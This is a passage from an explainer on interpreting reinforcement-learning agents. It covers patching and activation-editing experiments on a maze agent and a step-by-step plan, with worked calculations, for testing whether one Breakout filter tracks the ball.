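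They tested this with patching. In 200 mazes, they replaced the 11 maps with those from another maze and checked the agent's most probable action at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure is a control for the effect of swapping the maps at all. Most of the effect evidently depends on the cheese's position, though the maps also carry some other information that the agent uses.

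Setting a single value in one of the maps to 5.5, out of 32,768 values in that layer, often sent the agent to the corresponding place in the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. Success was measured by the average probability of each step along the path, which was 0.647 when one map was edited and 0.695 when all 11 were. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of locating it. The edits could not send the agent to some places, especially those far from the route to the top right corner.

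In another test, Mini and colleagues took the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. An experiment that only adds a signal could therefore have missed a feature that the agent uses.

The maze agent has a much deeper network than a DQN, and neither it nor the CoinRun agent computes Q-values for its actions. Still, both experiments showed that several parts of a network can carry the same information, which is an obstacle to studying one filter at a time.

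### A test plan for one filter

The third-layer Breakout filter discussed above has a top-activating state that shows a ball beside the left wall. Its average response was 7 for a ball moving left in the middle of the screen and 1 for a ball moving right. The following plan tests whether the agent uses this filter to follow the ball.

1. **Check the blend.** Apply the two controls, random weights and the other filters in the layer, to the filter's nine best states. If all the maps highlight the ball equally, the idea that this filter detects the ball has to rest on the states alone.

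2. **Write down the hypothesis.** In this case, the filter responds to a ball moving left, the later layers use the response to favour moving the paddle left, and the agent moves left as a result. Then measure the filter on new episodes. If it responds no more strongly to balls moving left than to balls moving right, the hypothesis is wrong.

3. **Edit the frames and measure the filter.** In 200 states with the ball moving left, keep the ball where it is in the newest frame and mirror its three older positions around it, so that it appears to be moving right. As a control, erase a single brick instead. If the response stays near 7 when the ball reverses, the filter doesn't detect its direction. In the top-activating state, erase the wall next to the ball. If the response stays at 12, the wall isn't the reason for the stronger response there.

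4. **Measure the agent on the same edits.** Record the difference g = Q(left) − Q(right) and the chosen action. If reversing the ball doesn't lower g, the agent isn't using the ball's direction in these states, and the filter can't be guiding it in the way the hypothesis claims.

5. **Ablate the filter.** Replace its 49 outputs with their averages over many states, and do the same for each of the other 63 filters in turn. The hypothesis predicts a lower g when the ball is moving left and little change when no ball is on the screen. If g falls no more than it does for a typical other filter, the agent doesn't depend on this filter alone. Ablating it together with the filters that respond most similarly shows whether they were compensating for it. If g still doesn't fall more than with an equally large random group, the hypothesis fails.

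The number of changed actions needs the same comparison with other filters, because a tiny disturbance can change which action has the highest Q-value when all the Q-values are almost equal, as they may be when the ball is far away.

Measuring a change in score takes many games. If the score has a standard deviation of 100 points between games, the difference between two averages of 100 games each has a standard error of 100 × √(2/100), or about 14 points, so a loss of 10 points could not be distinguished from chance. An unchanged score would refute the claim that the agent needs the filter to play well only if the experiment could have detected a loss large enough to matter.

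Patching then measures how much of the ball's influence passes through the filter. It runs the network on the original frames but uses the filter's feature map from the frames with the reversed ball. The filter's share of the effect is:

share = (g patched − g original) / (g edited − g original)

Suppose g is 0.8 for the original frames, −0.6 when the ball reverses and 0.45 when only this filter's map changes. The share is (0.45 − 0.8) / (−0.6 − 0.8) = 0.25. The agent uses the filter's information about direction, but changing this filter's map alone produces only a quarter of the effect. Because g is still positive, the agent would still move left. A share near zero, in states where the edit has a clear effect, would mean that this information reaches the Q-values through other parts of the network. Patching the filter together with similar ones would show whether the group produces the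 rest of the effect.
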